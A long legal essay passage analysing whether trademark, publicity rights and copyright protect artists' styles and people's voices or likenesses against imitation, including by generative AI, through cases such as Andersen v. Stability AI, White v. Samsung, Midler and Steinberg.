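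Orrick found some of these features vague and possibly too broad on their own, and he said the sample images alone would not have been enough. He also wrote that the artists have no protection over "simple, cartoony drawings" or "gritty fantasy paintings". The claim survived because he read the descriptions and images together with the CLIP theory, the names list and the showcase. This is a generous way to define a look, since the last three are about Midjourney. They may help prove copying or confusion, but another illustrator couldn't learn from them which combination of features belongs to Brom.

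Orrick left several of Midjourney's objections for later, including that the styles are functional and that free-speech law protects its use of the artists' names. Midjourney had also cited J. Thomas McCarthy's trademark treatise, where McCarthy writes that courts "have almost uniformly said no" to the question of whether an artist's style can be a trademark. Orrick thought the older cases did not readily fit a product that allegedly works as a trade dress database and advertises with artists' names. He wanted a full record before deciding, so the order doesn't hold that a style can be trade dress.

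A dispute over evidence in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2025) made clearer what the artists will have to prove. They asked for all of Midjourney's training data, beyond the public LAION image collections their complaint is about, and Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros refused in June 2025. She wrote that both trademark claims depend on whether Midjourney's use of the artists' names and styles was likely to cause confusion about their affiliation with the company. For false endorsement, the relevant evidence is the impression the names list gave. Trade dress requires comparing the artists' works with Midjourney's outputs, and she did not see how the training data bears on that comparison. A model could therefore infringe Rutkowski's trade dress without being trained on his work if its pictures misled buyers, and training on all of his work would not necessarily make it infringe.

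The artists will therefore need evidence about buyers, most obviously from a survey. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), opening expert reports are due on 8 December 2026. On 29 September 2027, Orrick will hear arguments about whether to decide the claims without a trial. He has not set a trial date, and no court has yet ruled on the merits.

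### Should a style count as a sign of origin?

The case for protection starts from the breadth of the trademark statute, which can protect a colour, a restaurant's décor or, in the words that *Wal-Mart* quotes, "almost anything at all that is capable of carrying meaning". Whether a look carries that meaning is a question of fact about buyers. If most buyers of fantasy art see an unsigned painting and think of Brom, the style identifies him as a signature would, and it is hard to see why a restaurant's décor should have better protection. The requirements of secondary meaning and confusion would exclude styles that merely belong to a genre. Knowing Machines' *Is GenAI allowed to produce outputs "in the style of" a human artist?* accepts that an artist could win on this basis, but says that generators are probably free to imitate styles in most cases.

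Generative AI strengthens the practical argument. A 2025 draft by Geddes, a legal scholar, points out that artists used to manage without legal rights to credit partly because few people had the skill to imitate them. In 2023 the illustrator Tomer Hanuka found 400 AI images in his style on sale under his name. The sellers clearly wronged him, but the case is weak support for owning a style because they used his name. A claim over the name would address that without giving him rights over people who merely draw like him.

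The opposing argument is that people usually buy a picture for its style. Under *Wal-Mart*, a buyer who sees a moody gothic painting will assume that the painter chose the mood to make it appealing, as with the penguin shaker. Under the test for aesthetic functionality, other fantasy painters would lose a real advantage if the law reserved that mood for Brom. The artists' lawyers reply, correctly, that an unlimited number of other styles remain available, but a buyer who wants a gothic painting won't be satisfied with one in another style.

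A trademark right in a style could also last indefinitely, as long as its owner kept using it, whereas copyright expires and doesn't cover styles. Angela Dunning, a lawyer for Midjourney, told Bolger (2025), in *Why my Midjourney AI case is one to watch*, that exclusive rights in styles would have significant implications for how art develops. Her client benefits from that argument, but the Supreme Court has had a similar worry. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), it held that the "origin" of goods in the Lanham Act means whoever made the physical goods, not the author of the ideas or expression in them. Judges have since used *Dastar* against trade dress claims that look like relabeled copyright claims, including one over a website's design that Tushnet (2015) reported in *dastar bars website trade dress claim that just repeats copyright allegations*. Geddes (2026) considers whether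 Congress should overturn *Dastar* and proposes a separate right to attribution for AI.

*Dastar* may be less of an obstacle here than it seems, because the artists also allege confusion about endorsement. Their harder problem is finding people who are confused. Someone who types "in the style of Sarah Andersen" into Midjourney knows that Andersen didn't draw the result. The confused person would have to be someone who sees the picture later, without the prompt, or who thinks Andersen licensed her style to the company. A survey would need to test one of these kinds of confusion specifically, using a control picture with the same subject and genre but without the features claimed as hers.

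That is feasible for Andersen. A researcher could change the striped shirt, the eyes and the way of drawing and still have a black-and-white comic about a young woman. It is much harder for Rutkowski. Without the lavish scene and the classical painting style, little of the look he described remains. If the control picture keeps them, it is still, by his own description, a Rutkowski.

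## When does evoking a person violate their rights?

At least in California, American law protects people against evocation more generously than it protects brands or painting styles. A person there can sue over an advertisement that merely calls them to mind, even if it misled nobody into thinking they had taken part. Courts reached that position in steps. In *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc* (1992), the Ninth Circuit reviewed the earlier steps and took the last one.

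The right of publicity began with cases about names and pictures. In 1960 the legal scholar William Prosser surveyed the privacy cases and found that people had sued over one or the other. He added that someone might take a person's identity by impersonation, without using either, but he knew of no such case.

### A racing car and two singers

In *Motschenbacher v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco* (1974), the tobacco company had made a television commercial from a photograph of Lothar Motschenbacher's racing car. He was driving, but his features weren't visible. The company had changed the car's number but kept its unusual markings, so people who followed racing could recognize him. The appeals court held that California would protect a person's interest in his own identity, and that a jury should decide whether the company had used his.

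In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing one of her hits in a television commercial. She declined, so the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler as possible. Several people told Midler they thought she had made the commercial. Her claim under section 3344, California's publicity statute, failed because the "voice" used was the other singer's and a "likeness" has to be visual. Her common-law claim succeeded because, in the court's words, "to impersonate her voice is to pirate her identity". The court limited its holding to deliberate imitation of a professional singer's distinctive, widely known voice to sell a product.

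Tom Waits, a singer with a famously gravelly voice and a policy of refusing commercials, relied on the same rule in *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992). To advertise corn chips, Frito-Lay's agency had hired a singer who had spent years performing Waits's songs. Frito-Lay argued that the advertisement borrowed only a style, and that nobody owns a style. The jurors had to find that the advertisement imitated Waits's voice closely enough that listeners who knew the voice believed they were hearing him. They awarded $375,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages for the imitation, and the appeals court upheld both.

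In all three cases, part of the audience was mistaken about who was in the advertisement, so the plaintiffs, unlike Vanna White, could complain of impersonation in the everyday sense.

### The robot beside the game board

White turned the letters on *Wheel of Fortune*, a television game show with about forty million daily viewers. Samsung ran a series of magazine ads joking that its products would still be in use in the next century. The ad for video recorders showed a robot in a blond wig, evening gown and jewellery beside a board like the one on the show, with the caption "Longest-running game show. 2012 A.D." Samsung and its agency called it the "Vanna White" ad among themselves. The other celebrities in the series had agreed to appear, but nobody had asked White or paid her.

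Vanna White lost her claim against Samsung under section 3344 of the California Civil Code. The robot in Samsung's advertisement had mechanical features, and the judges did not think it was her "likeness". They contrasted it with a manikin moulded to her precise features, which suggests that a close physical copy might have counted as a likeness. They did not decide when a caricature becomes one.

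Samsung argued that the common law was just as narrow. In an earlier case about photographs of Clint Eastwood, a California court had listed what a claimant could plead:

1. the defendant used the claimant's identity;
2. the defendant took the claimant's name or likeness to its own advantage;
3. the claimant had not consented;
4. injury resulted.

The trial judge had dismissed White's claim on the second point. The appeal judges replied that the Eastwood court had said a claim "may be" pleaded this way. That case involved a name and photographs, so the court had no reason to consider other ways. The appeal judges read "name or likeness" as Prosser's description of the cases that existed in 1960. They also relied on a Michigan-law case in which a company sold portable toilets as "Here's Johnny", the words that introduced Johnny Carson on television every night. The company lost even though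 it had used neither his likeness nor his voice. If the law listed nine forbidden methods, the appeal judges wrote, a clever advertiser would find a tenth, and the most famous people would suffer most because they are the easiest to evoke indirectly.

The judges then explained that several common features can together identify one person. Many women wear long gowns, blond hair and large jewellery, and some of them may also turn letters on a board, but only White did so on what looked like the *Wheel of Fortune* set. The judges also imagined a bald robot in a red basketball uniform with the number 23, dunking with its tongue out, and thought any sports fan would recognize it as Michael Jordan.

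White also got a jury trial on her false endorsement claim under the Lanham Act, where she did have to show likely confusion. The judges were more cautious about this claim. White had no evidence of actual confusion and the figure was plainly a robot, but readers who knew that the other celebrities in the series were endorsing Samsung might have assumed that she was too. A jury later awarded her $403,000.

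Judge Arthur Alarcon, who agreed with the majority about the statute and dissented on the rest, accepted that anyone who saw the advertisement would think of White, but he thought that was different from depicting her. In the earlier cases, the car, the voice or the phrase was the only clue to who the person was, and it suggested someone who wasn't there. Here the reader could see that the figure was a robot, and thought of White because of the part she played, which she did not own. Alarcon also noted that when California amended section 3344 in 1984, ten years after *Motschenbacher*, it added "voice" and "signature" but not "identity". This is a good reading of the statute but a weaker reading of the common law, which judges had been extending on their own, though Alarcon could find no California court that had extended it so far.

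### A right to stop people being reminded

The full court declined Samsung's request to rehear the case. Kozinski (1993), joined by two colleagues, dissented from that refusal in *White v. Samsung Electronics America, Inc*. He objected that advertisers could now commit a legal wrong simply by reminding the public of a celebrity.

The majority feared that a narrow rule would "eviscerate" White's rights. Kozinski replied that intellectual property laws forbid only certain kinds of taking, so a use they don't forbid takes nothing away from the owner's rights. A novelist may not copy *Presumed Innocent*, Scott Turow's legal thriller, but may write about an idealistic young prosecutor on trial for a crime he did not commit, even if every reader thinks of Turow. Kozinski also argued that nobody would think of White without the game board, and that a brunette or a monkey in a wig beside it would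 bring her to mind as well as the robot did. He concluded that the court had given her a right in "what she does for a living".

The board was certainly the main reason the ad evoked White, though perhaps not the only one. Without the figure in a gown turning letters, the set would have evoked the show but not its hostess. But Kozinski is right that the combination belongs at least as much to the programme's producers as to White.

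A right to stop evocation conflicts with copyright law, which lets anyone make a parody that doesn't borrow too much and lets the owner of a show license adaptations of it. Nobody can parody *Star Wars* without evoking the actors, so the right gives each actor a veto over parodies and licensed adaptations. *Copyright Preemption and the Right of Publicity* centres on *Wendt v. Host International*, in which a chain of airport bars licensed to use characters from the sitcom *Cheers* installed robots based on two of the show's bar regulars. The actors who played them sued. The trial judge found the robots' faces totally different from theirs, but the Ninth Circuit revived the case because a jury might reasonably find the robots enough like the two men.

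Kozinski also objected that a Californian's right follows them everywhere, so an advertiser in Florida could owe money because a character reminded people in Reno of their local news presenter, someone the advertiser had never heard of. He objected on free speech grounds too, because copyright and trademark control particular ways of referring to something, while the new right covered every way of bringing a person to mind. The majority had dismissed the free speech argument because Samsung was advertising, without applying the Supreme Court's test for restrictions on commercial speech, which requires the government to show a substantial interest and a rule tailored to it.

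The law professor Stacey Dogan named this power in the title of a 2003 article, *An Exclusive Right to Evoke*. Three years later, Dogan and Lemley's *What the Right of Publicity Can Learn from Trademark Law* offered a fuller theory. It traced the trouble to the lack of any agreed reason for the right, which left judges with no principled way to decide which aspects of a person the law protects or what counts as commercial use. The right had grown until it covered "virtually any reference to an individual that brings financial benefit to someone else". Dogan and Lemley would rebuild it on trademark law's reasons, chiefly preventing confusion about endorsement and protecting a famous identity from dilution, and subject it to the same limits. Under such a rule White would have kept her endorsement claim, and *Midler* and *Waits* would come out the same way. A claim based only on readers thinking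 of her would probably fail, as a brand owner's similar claim does without proof of harm.

### Why protect an identity at all?

The majority in *White* rejected the charge that it was suppressing jokes. It reasoned that an advertisement that exploits a celebrity's fame works only by evoking the celebrity, and "the more effective the evocation, the better the advertisement". If Samsung had depicted only a generic hostess, it would have owed White nothing, but the advertisement wouldn't have been funny. The judges thought free speech would defeat most claims over parodies that aren't advertisements. On this view, the advertiser should have paid for the evocation itself, and it matters little whether anyone was confused.

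Advertisers value White's identity, but it doesn't follow that she should be the one to sell it. They also value the look of a gothic painting, which belongs to no one. The usual next argument is that celebrities earned their fame by hard work. Madow (1993) disputes this, partly because audiences and the media also make a star. The *White* majority conceded much of that by protecting fame that comes from "dumb luck". An economist might still say that the right encourages people to develop valuable identities, but no one had tested that claim for most of the right's history. *Publicity Rights and Integrated IP Strategy* (2025) was, by its own account, the first empirical study of publicity rights.

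Others defend the right without relying on incentives. Gervais and Holmes, in *Fame, Property & Identity*, treat it as protecting the person's identity rather than consumers, which would make Dogan and Lemley's requirement of confusion irrelevant. Haemmerli, a legal scholar, draws on Kant to base the right on autonomy, so that a person's need to control how others use their identity is moral as well as economic. Autonomy explains the sound-alike cases well, since Waits objected to commercials and the public heard what seemed to be him singing one. It explains the robot less well, because nobody who saw it could have thought that White had done or said anything.

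Post and Rothman make this sorting explicit by dividing the right of publicity into four rights, concerned with performance, commercial value, control and dignity. The first covers a clone that replaces a voice actor, and the second covers an advertisement that uses up a star's value as an endorser. Treating the four as one makes it easy to justify a broad right by the most sympathetic injury and then apply it to the least sympathetic one.

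### The transformative-use defence

In *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001), California's Supreme Court held that free speech protects a work that uses a celebrity's likeness as raw material and mainly expresses the artist's own ideas, but not one that is essentially just a depiction of the celebrity. The court adapted this test from copyright's fair use doctrine. When the answer is unclear, judges can consider where the product's value comes from, and a work that sells mainly for some reason other than the celebrity's fame is usually protected. Gary Saderup had sold T-shirts with his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, a comedy trio. He lost because the drawing, though skilful, was literal.

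In *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003), the California Supreme Court sided with DC Comics, which had turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into villainous half-worm brothers named Autumn. In *Kirby v. Sega* (2006), a singer complained that a video game's dancing space reporter borrowed her look and catchphrase. A California appeals court found that the character had enough new elements to be protected even if the singer had inspired it.

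Electronic Arts' college football games left out players' names but matched their shirt numbers, builds, skin tones and home states. In *Keller v. Electronic Arts* (2013), the Ninth Circuit held that showing a quarterback playing virtual football, the sport that had made him known, was not transformative.

The defence is therefore more likely to succeed the further a work moves from the person, which is also when claimants more often rely on a *White*-style claim. This answers much of Kozinski's objection for novels, games and films. It helps advertisers much less, because *Comedy III* concerned expressive works and the court noted that the T-shirts did not advertise some other product. An AI-made song in a star's cloned voice would fall between these cases. The melody and words may be new, but the star would still be portrayed doing what made them famous, as in *Keller*.

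### Synthetic voices

In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a talking version of ChatGPT with a warm female voice called Sky. The voice reminded many listeners of Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI system in the film *Her*. Johansson said that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had asked her to voice the product in September 2023, that she had refused, and that he had approached her agent again two days before the demonstration. On the day of the demonstration, Altman posted the word "her". OpenAI withdrew the voice and said it was the natural voice of another actress, hired before anyone contacted Johansson.

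Johansson never sued, so no court decided whether *Midler* applied. Both women had refused an offer, and Johansson's voice would easily pass as distinctive and widely known. Deliberate imitation would be harder to prove. If the company had cast the actress first and never told her whom to sound like, the later offer to Johansson shows at most that Altman noticed the resemblance and liked it. But people could tell from his post whose voice they were meant to hear, much as readers could tell from the game board whom the robot represented. A claim based on identity as a whole, as in *White*, could use the post as part of the evocation. Such a claim might also avoid the problem of intent, since California's judge-made right, unlike section 3344, allows no defence of mistake or inadvertence.

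David Greene's suit over the NotebookLM host raises the same issue with a less famous plaintiff. He may have less trouble proving fame than a brand owner would, because under *Waits* a voice is widely known if many people across a fairly large area know it, and Greene presented NPR's national morning programme for years. The harder question is again what Google did. If the company copied recordings of him or directed an actor to sound like him, his case is close to *Midler*. If the paid actor naturally sounds like him, Greene is asking the court to stop another man from selling that man's own voice, and *Midler* gives Greene little help.

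Another difference from the singers' cases is that Google and OpenAI offered the voice as part of the product, whereas Ford used a voice to sell cars. *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), in the federal trial court in Manhattan, suggests that making the voice part of the product can help a claimant under a publicity statute but hurt one under trademark law. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors, had recorded scripts for anonymous clients on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelancers. They say the clients told them the recordings were for research or internal tests. Lovo, which sells software that reads text aloud, later offered synthetic voices called "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman", in which the actors recognised their own voices.

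In July 2025 Judge Paul Oetken let the actors Lehrman and Sage go ahead with claims against Lovo under New York's publicity statute, along with claims for breach of contract and deceptive business practices. He read the statute's protection of a person's "voice" as covering an AI clone. The *Midler* court had read the same word in California's statute more narrowly, but that case involved a human imitator. New York's statute doesn't require fame, so it didn't matter that the public had never heard of Lehrman or Sage. Oetken dismissed the trademark claims because the voices, as the actors described them, were the product they sold and didn't identify the source of another product. The ruling took the actors' account as true, so it doesn't establish what Lovo did.

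### Readily identifiable and highly realistic

Legislators have begun to regulate simulated voices and faces. Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act, which took effect in July 2024, protects any sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it is the person's actual voice or a simulation. This removes the obstacle Midler faced under California's statute. The Act also applies to people who distribute software whose primary purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission.

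The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in May, would give everyone, famous or not, a national right over digital replicas of themselves, lasting between ten and seventy years after death. A "digital replica" is a newly created, computer-generated, "highly realistic" representation that is "readily identifiable" as a person's voice or visual likeness, where the person did not actually perform or someone materially altered the performance. Anyone who published an unauthorised replica would be liable, even if nobody was selling anything, provided they knew it was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out. Platforms would have to take replicas down after notice. News, documentary, commentary, satire and parody are largely exempt, and so are makers of general-purpose tools. A company would be liable for a tool only if the tool was primarily designed or marketed to replicate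 specific people without permission, or had little other commercial use.

This is the fourth version of the bill in about three years, according to Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by unanimous voice vote on 18 June (Donaldson 2026), replacing the introduced text with its own. On 30 September Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of the sponsors, tried to pass it in the full Senate, but fellow Republican Ted Cruz alone blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. According to the sponsors' summary, Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, the bill would override future state laws on digital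 replicas.

The Tennessee Act applies to a voice only if people can readily tell whose it is. The federal bill also requires realism. The table assumes that an AI system made each output.

| Output | Readily identifiable as the person? | Highly realistic? |
|---|---|---|
| A jingle in Bette Midler's voice | Yes | Yes |
| The robot at the game board | Yes, but because of the set | No |
| Motschenbacher's car, with his face hidden | To racing fans | The car is, but no face or voice is present |
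| A podcast voice that some listeners take for David Greene | Disputed | Yes |
| A gothic painting in Gerald Brom's manner | Perhaps, to collectors | It doesn't depict Brom |

A requirement that the person be readily identifiable excludes faint or divided evocations, such as a voice that reminds half its listeners of one singer and half of another. It also excludes a resemblance that people notice only after someone points it out, which could matter in a case like Sky's if few listeners had thought of Johansson before the post. The bill's definition doesn't say which listeners must recognize the person or what percentage of them must do so. Lehrman's friends and clients would recognize his voice at once, but the general public would not. If strangers had to recognize the voice, a right meant for everyone would in practice protect mostly celebrities.

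The bill covers only highly realistic replicas, so it excludes some evocations that may be obvious. Nobody would mistake the Samsung robot for a woman, so the bill would not cover it, no matter how many readers recognized Vanna White. Nor would it cover a cartoon of a politician or a puppet with a star's hair and gestures. Most of what Kozinski feared losing is in this group, and the bill would leave it alone even without the parody exemption. The bill would cover a photorealistic double saying things the real person never said, which is the use that autonomy arguments are strongest against. An advertiser could still exploit a celebrity's appeal without paying by using a deliberately unrealistic likeness, and *White* would remain the main legal obstacle.

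Neither threshold depends on how the developer made the voice. If a model trained only on a consenting actor produces a voice that people readily identify as Greene's, the voice seems to meet both, though the actor has as good a claim to the sound as Greene does. The bill addresses this only through its knowledge requirement. Google could say it did not know of any unauthorised replica because it believed it had none, and a court would have to decide whether Google could still rely on that belief after receiving a letter from Greene's lawyers.

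### A right against imitators of style

Neither law would help the illustrator in the cola film, because a style is neither a voice nor a face. In 2023 Adobe, which sells an image generator called Firefly, proposed a federal right to fill that gap, which it called the FAIR Act (Federal Anti-Impersonation Right). An artist could sue someone who used AI tools to intentionally impersonate the artist's work or likeness for commercial gain. The law would set damages in advance, so artists would not have to prove their losses. Someone who produced a picture in a similar style by accident, or without ever having seen the artist's work, would owe nothing.

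Adobe's threshold therefore depends mainly on the user's purpose, and less on how strongly the picture recalls the artist. It resembles the rule in *Midler*, except that the person imitated need not be famous. Intent would be easier to prove than it was in Ford's case, because a prompt containing an artist's name records whom the user meant to imitate. The threshold would not cover a user who gets the same picture by describing thick outlines and flat colours, or the cola company, whose film acquired a living illustrator's style without anybody asking for it. It would also put liability on the person using the tool, which suits Adobe because it sells one.

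Adobe's proposed right against impersonation would need to define "impersonate." The people who sold AI images under Tomer Hanuka's name were impersonating him under any definition. A seller who offers prints "inspired by" Hanuka and clearly labels them as AI-made also imitates him deliberately and for money, but tells buyers he didn't make them. If the definition covers that seller, the proposal would let artists stop others from deliberately evoking their style; otherwise, it would give Hanuka little beyond a claim over the use of his name.

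## Does copyright protect a style?

A lawyer would probably tell the illustrator whose manner appears in the cola film that copyright doesn't protect style. Section 102(b) of the US Copyright Act denies protection to any idea, method or concept, however an author presents it, and a way of drawing looks a lot like a method. The Supreme Court took that view in *Baker v. Selden* (1879). *Copyrighting Style* (Buccafusco, 2025) recounts one of the Court's examples, a book that teaches perspective. The author would own the copyright in the book, but anyone could use the modes of drawing it described, even if they were new.

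The rule makes sense because an author gets a copyright without any examination, just by recording something minimally creative, and it usually lasts for the author's life plus seventy years. If copyright covered techniques, the first Impressionist could have stopped everyone else from painting in short, visible dabs until long after the movement had ended.

Copyright is supposed to protect the way an author expresses an idea, and an illustrator's choices of line, colour and shading are part of that expression. Buccafusco, a law professor at Duke University, finds American judges about evenly split over whether style is idea or expression, and thinks both sides are right.

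### Separating ideas from expression

A copyright owner has to prove that the copyright is valid, that the defendant copied from the work, and that the copying took too much of its protected expression. Someone who draws the same picture without having seen the original does not infringe the copyright, even if everyone who sees the picture thinks of the original. Trademark dilution law does not require proof of copying. Against an AI company, a copyright owner can use the training data as evidence that the model learned from the work.

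Courts use similarity to decide both whether the defendant copied and whether the copying went too far, and judges sometimes confuse the two questions. A shared spelling mistake is good evidence that one writer copied another, even though copyright doesn't protect the mistake. Substantial similarity, the test of whether the copying went too far, counts only similarities in what copyright protects.

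Judge Learned Hand explained in *Nichols v. Universal Pictures* (1930), a case about a play, why it is hard to say where copyright protection ends. Anyone can summarise a play in increasingly general terms, leaving out more of its incidents each time, until only the theme is left. At some point, the summaries become too general for copyright to protect. If *Twelfth Night* were still in copyright, Hand wrote, a rival might infringe by imitating Sir Toby Belch closely enough, but not by writing about a riotous knight who annoys the household. He did not think anyone could fix the boundary in advance.

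The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, built a three-step procedure on Hand's idea in *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), a software dispute. To see how it would work on a picture, suppose the illustrator published a drawing of a bakery at dusk. A cat sits on the step, the houses lean in over the shop, and everything has thick outlines and flat areas of coral and teal.

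1. Abstraction: describe the drawing at several levels, from "a street at dusk", through "a bakery under leaning houses in two flat colours", down to the position of each line.
2. Filtration: at each level, remove what nobody can own. That includes ideas, techniques such as flat colour, facts, anything the illustrator borrowed, and stock elements that almost any street at dusk would contain.
3. Comparison: look at what remains, and decide whether the defendant took a substantial part of it.

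The film shows a different street, with no bakery and no cat. Once a judge has set aside the outlines and flat colours as techniques, almost nothing is left to compare, and the illustrator loses. An advertiser who had kept the leaning houses, the cat and the arrangement of coral and teal, and only changed the bakery into a café, would be much more likely to lose.

Filtration can also remove too much. Every picture consists of lines, colours and subjects that nobody owns, so a judge who discards them one at a time will end up with nothing. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a case about a telephone directory, the Supreme Court held that names and numbers are free to copy but that an author can own an original selection and arrangement of them. The directory's alphabetical list wasn't original enough. The same principle lets an illustrator own a particular combination of ordinary elements,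 and most arguments for protecting style depend on it.

### Total concept and feel

The Ninth Circuit, which covers Hollywood and Silicon Valley, has a two-part test for substantial similarity, and the claimant has to pass both parts. In the extrinsic test, judges filter out the unprotected elements and compare the objective features that remain, with help from expert witnesses if necessary. They can reject a claim at this stage without a trial. In the intrinsic test, jurors decide, without experts and without breaking the works into elements, whether an ordinary reasonable person would find the two similar in "total concept and feel".

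Judge Anthony Johnstone traced the history of the phrase "total concept and feel" in a concurring opinion in the Ninth Circuit's *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026), a case about a tattoo. It comes from a 1970 case about a company that copied the phrases, lettering, characters and layout of a competitor's greeting cards. Most of those elements were free to use separately, but the judges held that the cards as wholes were the same "in total concept and feel". The phrase then meant roughly what lawyers now call selection and arrangement.

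In *Krofft v. McDonald's* (1977), the phrase became part of a formal test. The makers of *H.R. Pufnstuf*, a children's television show, said McDonald's had based its advertising character Mayor McCheese on theirs. The court used the extrinsic test to compare the ideas behind the two works and the intrinsic test to compare their expression. It upheld the jury's verdict against McDonald's despite differences in the characters' clothes, colours, features and mannerisms.

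Over the next thirteen years, judges added so many elements to the extrinsic test, including theme and mood, that it came to cover expression as well. In *Shaw v. Lindheim* (1990), the court relabelled the two parts as objective and subjective. It kept the intrinsic test while admitting that it was now "virtually devoid of analysis".

The intrinsic test is the closest American copyright law comes to a test of evocation, since it depends on an ordinary viewer's overall impression. It differs from the tests for brands and celebrities because jurors are shown the earlier work and compare the two, whereas Vanna White's case depended on readers thinking of her when they saw the robot. A picture could therefore meet the intrinsic test even if it would not have reminded any member of the public of the earlier work.

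### A New Yorker cover and a Cubist portrait

Artists' lawyers cite *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures* (1987) more often than any other case on style. Saul Steinberg's famous cover for *The New Yorker* shows Manhattan as a self-absorbed resident might see it. A few city blocks fill the foreground, followed by the Hudson River, a dull rectangle for the rest of the United States, and Russia, China and Japan as specks on the horizon. The poster that Columbia Pictures commissioned for its film *Moscow on the Hudson* was modelled on the cover, but it faced the other way, showed different landmarks and added three of the film's characters.

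Judge Louis Stanton, of the federal trial court in Manhattan, ruled for Steinberg without a trial. He wrote that "style is one ingredient of 'expression'", and that the poster shared the "sketchy, whimsical style" for which Steinberg was known. He also noted that both pictures looked down across about four detailed blocks to a river and the world beyond, with less and less detail towards the horizon. Both had a narrow band of blue wash for the sky, a red line for the horizon and childlike, spiky lettering. He thought some of the buildings, windows and cars in one could have been mistaken for those in the other.

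Buccafusco criticises the judge for not separating two questions, whether Columbia's illustrator had copied and whether he had copied too much. The poster's recognisable use of Steinberg's style is excellent evidence of copying, but weaker evidence that Columbia took something Steinberg owned. The layout matters more for the second question. Columbia would have had a much stronger defence if its poster had shown a dentist's waiting room in Steinberg's spiky line. The court did not decide who would have won that case, though people often cite the judgment as if it had.

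In *Dave Grossman Designs v. Bortin* (1972), a maker of statues of children accused a competitor of copying their design and style. The Illinois trial judge gave the example of Picasso, who might hold a copyright in a Cubist portrait of three women. Other artists could still paint in the Cubist style, and even paint three women in it, without infringing, as long as they didn't substantially copy his picture.

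The two decisions contain opposite statements about whether style is expression, but they fit together fairly well. A painter who put Picasso's three women in the same poses, with the same planes and colours, would be in Columbia's position, while one who only learned from Picasso how to break up a face would not.

Later judges have mostly insisted on a comparison with a particular work. In *Hayuk v. Starbucks* (2016), the painter Maya Hayuk, known for overlapping rays of bright colour, objected to a Starbucks campaign built on similar rays. According to her complaint, the advertising agency had first asked her to do the work and she had refused, as Bette Midler had in her case. Hayuk argued that Starbucks had taken the "core" of her work as a whole, but she didn't show that any advertisement closely resembled a particular painting. The judge called that core a set of unprotected ideas and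 methods and dismissed the claim. Hayuk's evidence of deliberate imitation could show that Starbucks had copied her, but not that it had copied protected expression.

### The argument that some style already has protection

Sobel (2024), a researcher at Cornell Tech, calls the slogan "you can't copyright style" meaningless at best and probably wrong in *Elements of Style*. He describes what judges already do without endorsing it.

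His argument starts from the word "style," which can mean a genre such as anime, the manner of one artist, or the look of a single picture. Nobody can own a genre. But the look of a single picture is the combined effect of many small choices, and it is settled law that a combination of unprotected elements can be protected expression. The claim that style is never protected therefore holds only if "style" means just the unprotected part, which makes the claim true by definition and no help in deciding a case.

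Sobel also discusses *Franklin Mint v. National Wildlife Art Exchange* (1978), in which a painter sold the copyright in a picture of cardinals and then painted another very like it. The Third Circuit found no infringement. It reasoned that a painting of almost photographic accuracy has only a weak copyright, because any accurate picture of the birds will look much the same, and it suggested that an Impressionist's copyright would be stronger. Sobel follows Rebecca Tushnet in objecting that realism is itself a style, since real cardinals are not flat, shadowless and set against pure white. On his reading, a style gets little protection when viewers look past it to the subject, but may get more when they notice the style itself.

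If he is right, artists with the most conspicuous styles can claim the most protection. This is plausible for a single picture, because a close imitation of a Monet copies many visible choices that another painter of the same cathedral would not have had to make.

His most contested argument is that judges sometimes look beyond a single work, especially for fictional characters. In a 1995 case, a California judge stopped Honda from showing a commercial with a suave man in a dinner jacket, a beautiful companion, a car chase and a grotesque villain. The judge compared the commercial with James Bond as he had developed over sixteen films. In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), the Ninth Circuit protected the Batmobile, although the car had looked different in the comics, a television series and a film. Sobel suggests that if a character can emerge from many works, perhaps an artist's expression can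 too. He adds that no federal appeals court has rejected the idea in a binding opinion.

That last point is little help to artists, because trial judges who have considered the idea outside character cases have mostly rejected it. Sobel finds the Bond decision unconvincing. The analogy between a style and a character is also weaker than it looks. Batman's car has a name, an owner and traits that people can list, and the Ninth Circuit requires those traits to be consistent. A manner of drawing can be applied to any subject, so a right over it would cover far more pictures.

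### Works and bodies of work

Buccafusco's main objection is that the Copyright Act protects individual works and gives an artist no extra rights for having made several that look alike. He imagines six paintings by six different people, each of whom can stop close copies of their own picture. If one person had painted all six and could also claim the style the paintings share, that person could stop even paintings that do not resemble any particular one of the six.

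If copyright protected style, artists who sold their copyrights could lose the right to work in their own style. In the cardinal case, the buyer of the first painting might have claimed the painter's style and stopped him from using it. A publisher that had bought an illustrator's drawings could do the same to the illustrator. The Bond decision has a similar flaw, because the studio that sued Honda did not own two other Bond films, and their owners could have claimed the same style.

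Buccafusco also argues that copyright shouldn't reward fame. Judge Stanton gave weight to people's recognition of Steinberg's manner, but few illustrators have a manner the public would recognise, and the law doesn't give their pictures a narrower copyright for that reason. In the litigation over Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince, the Second Circuit refused to excuse Warhol's use of a photograph merely because the result was recognisably a Warhol, saying that doing so would create a "celebrity-plagiarist privilege". Buccafusco thinks a famous artist who sues should get no privilege either. Public recognition, which helps brand owners and celebrities, would then matter in copyright only as evidence of copying.

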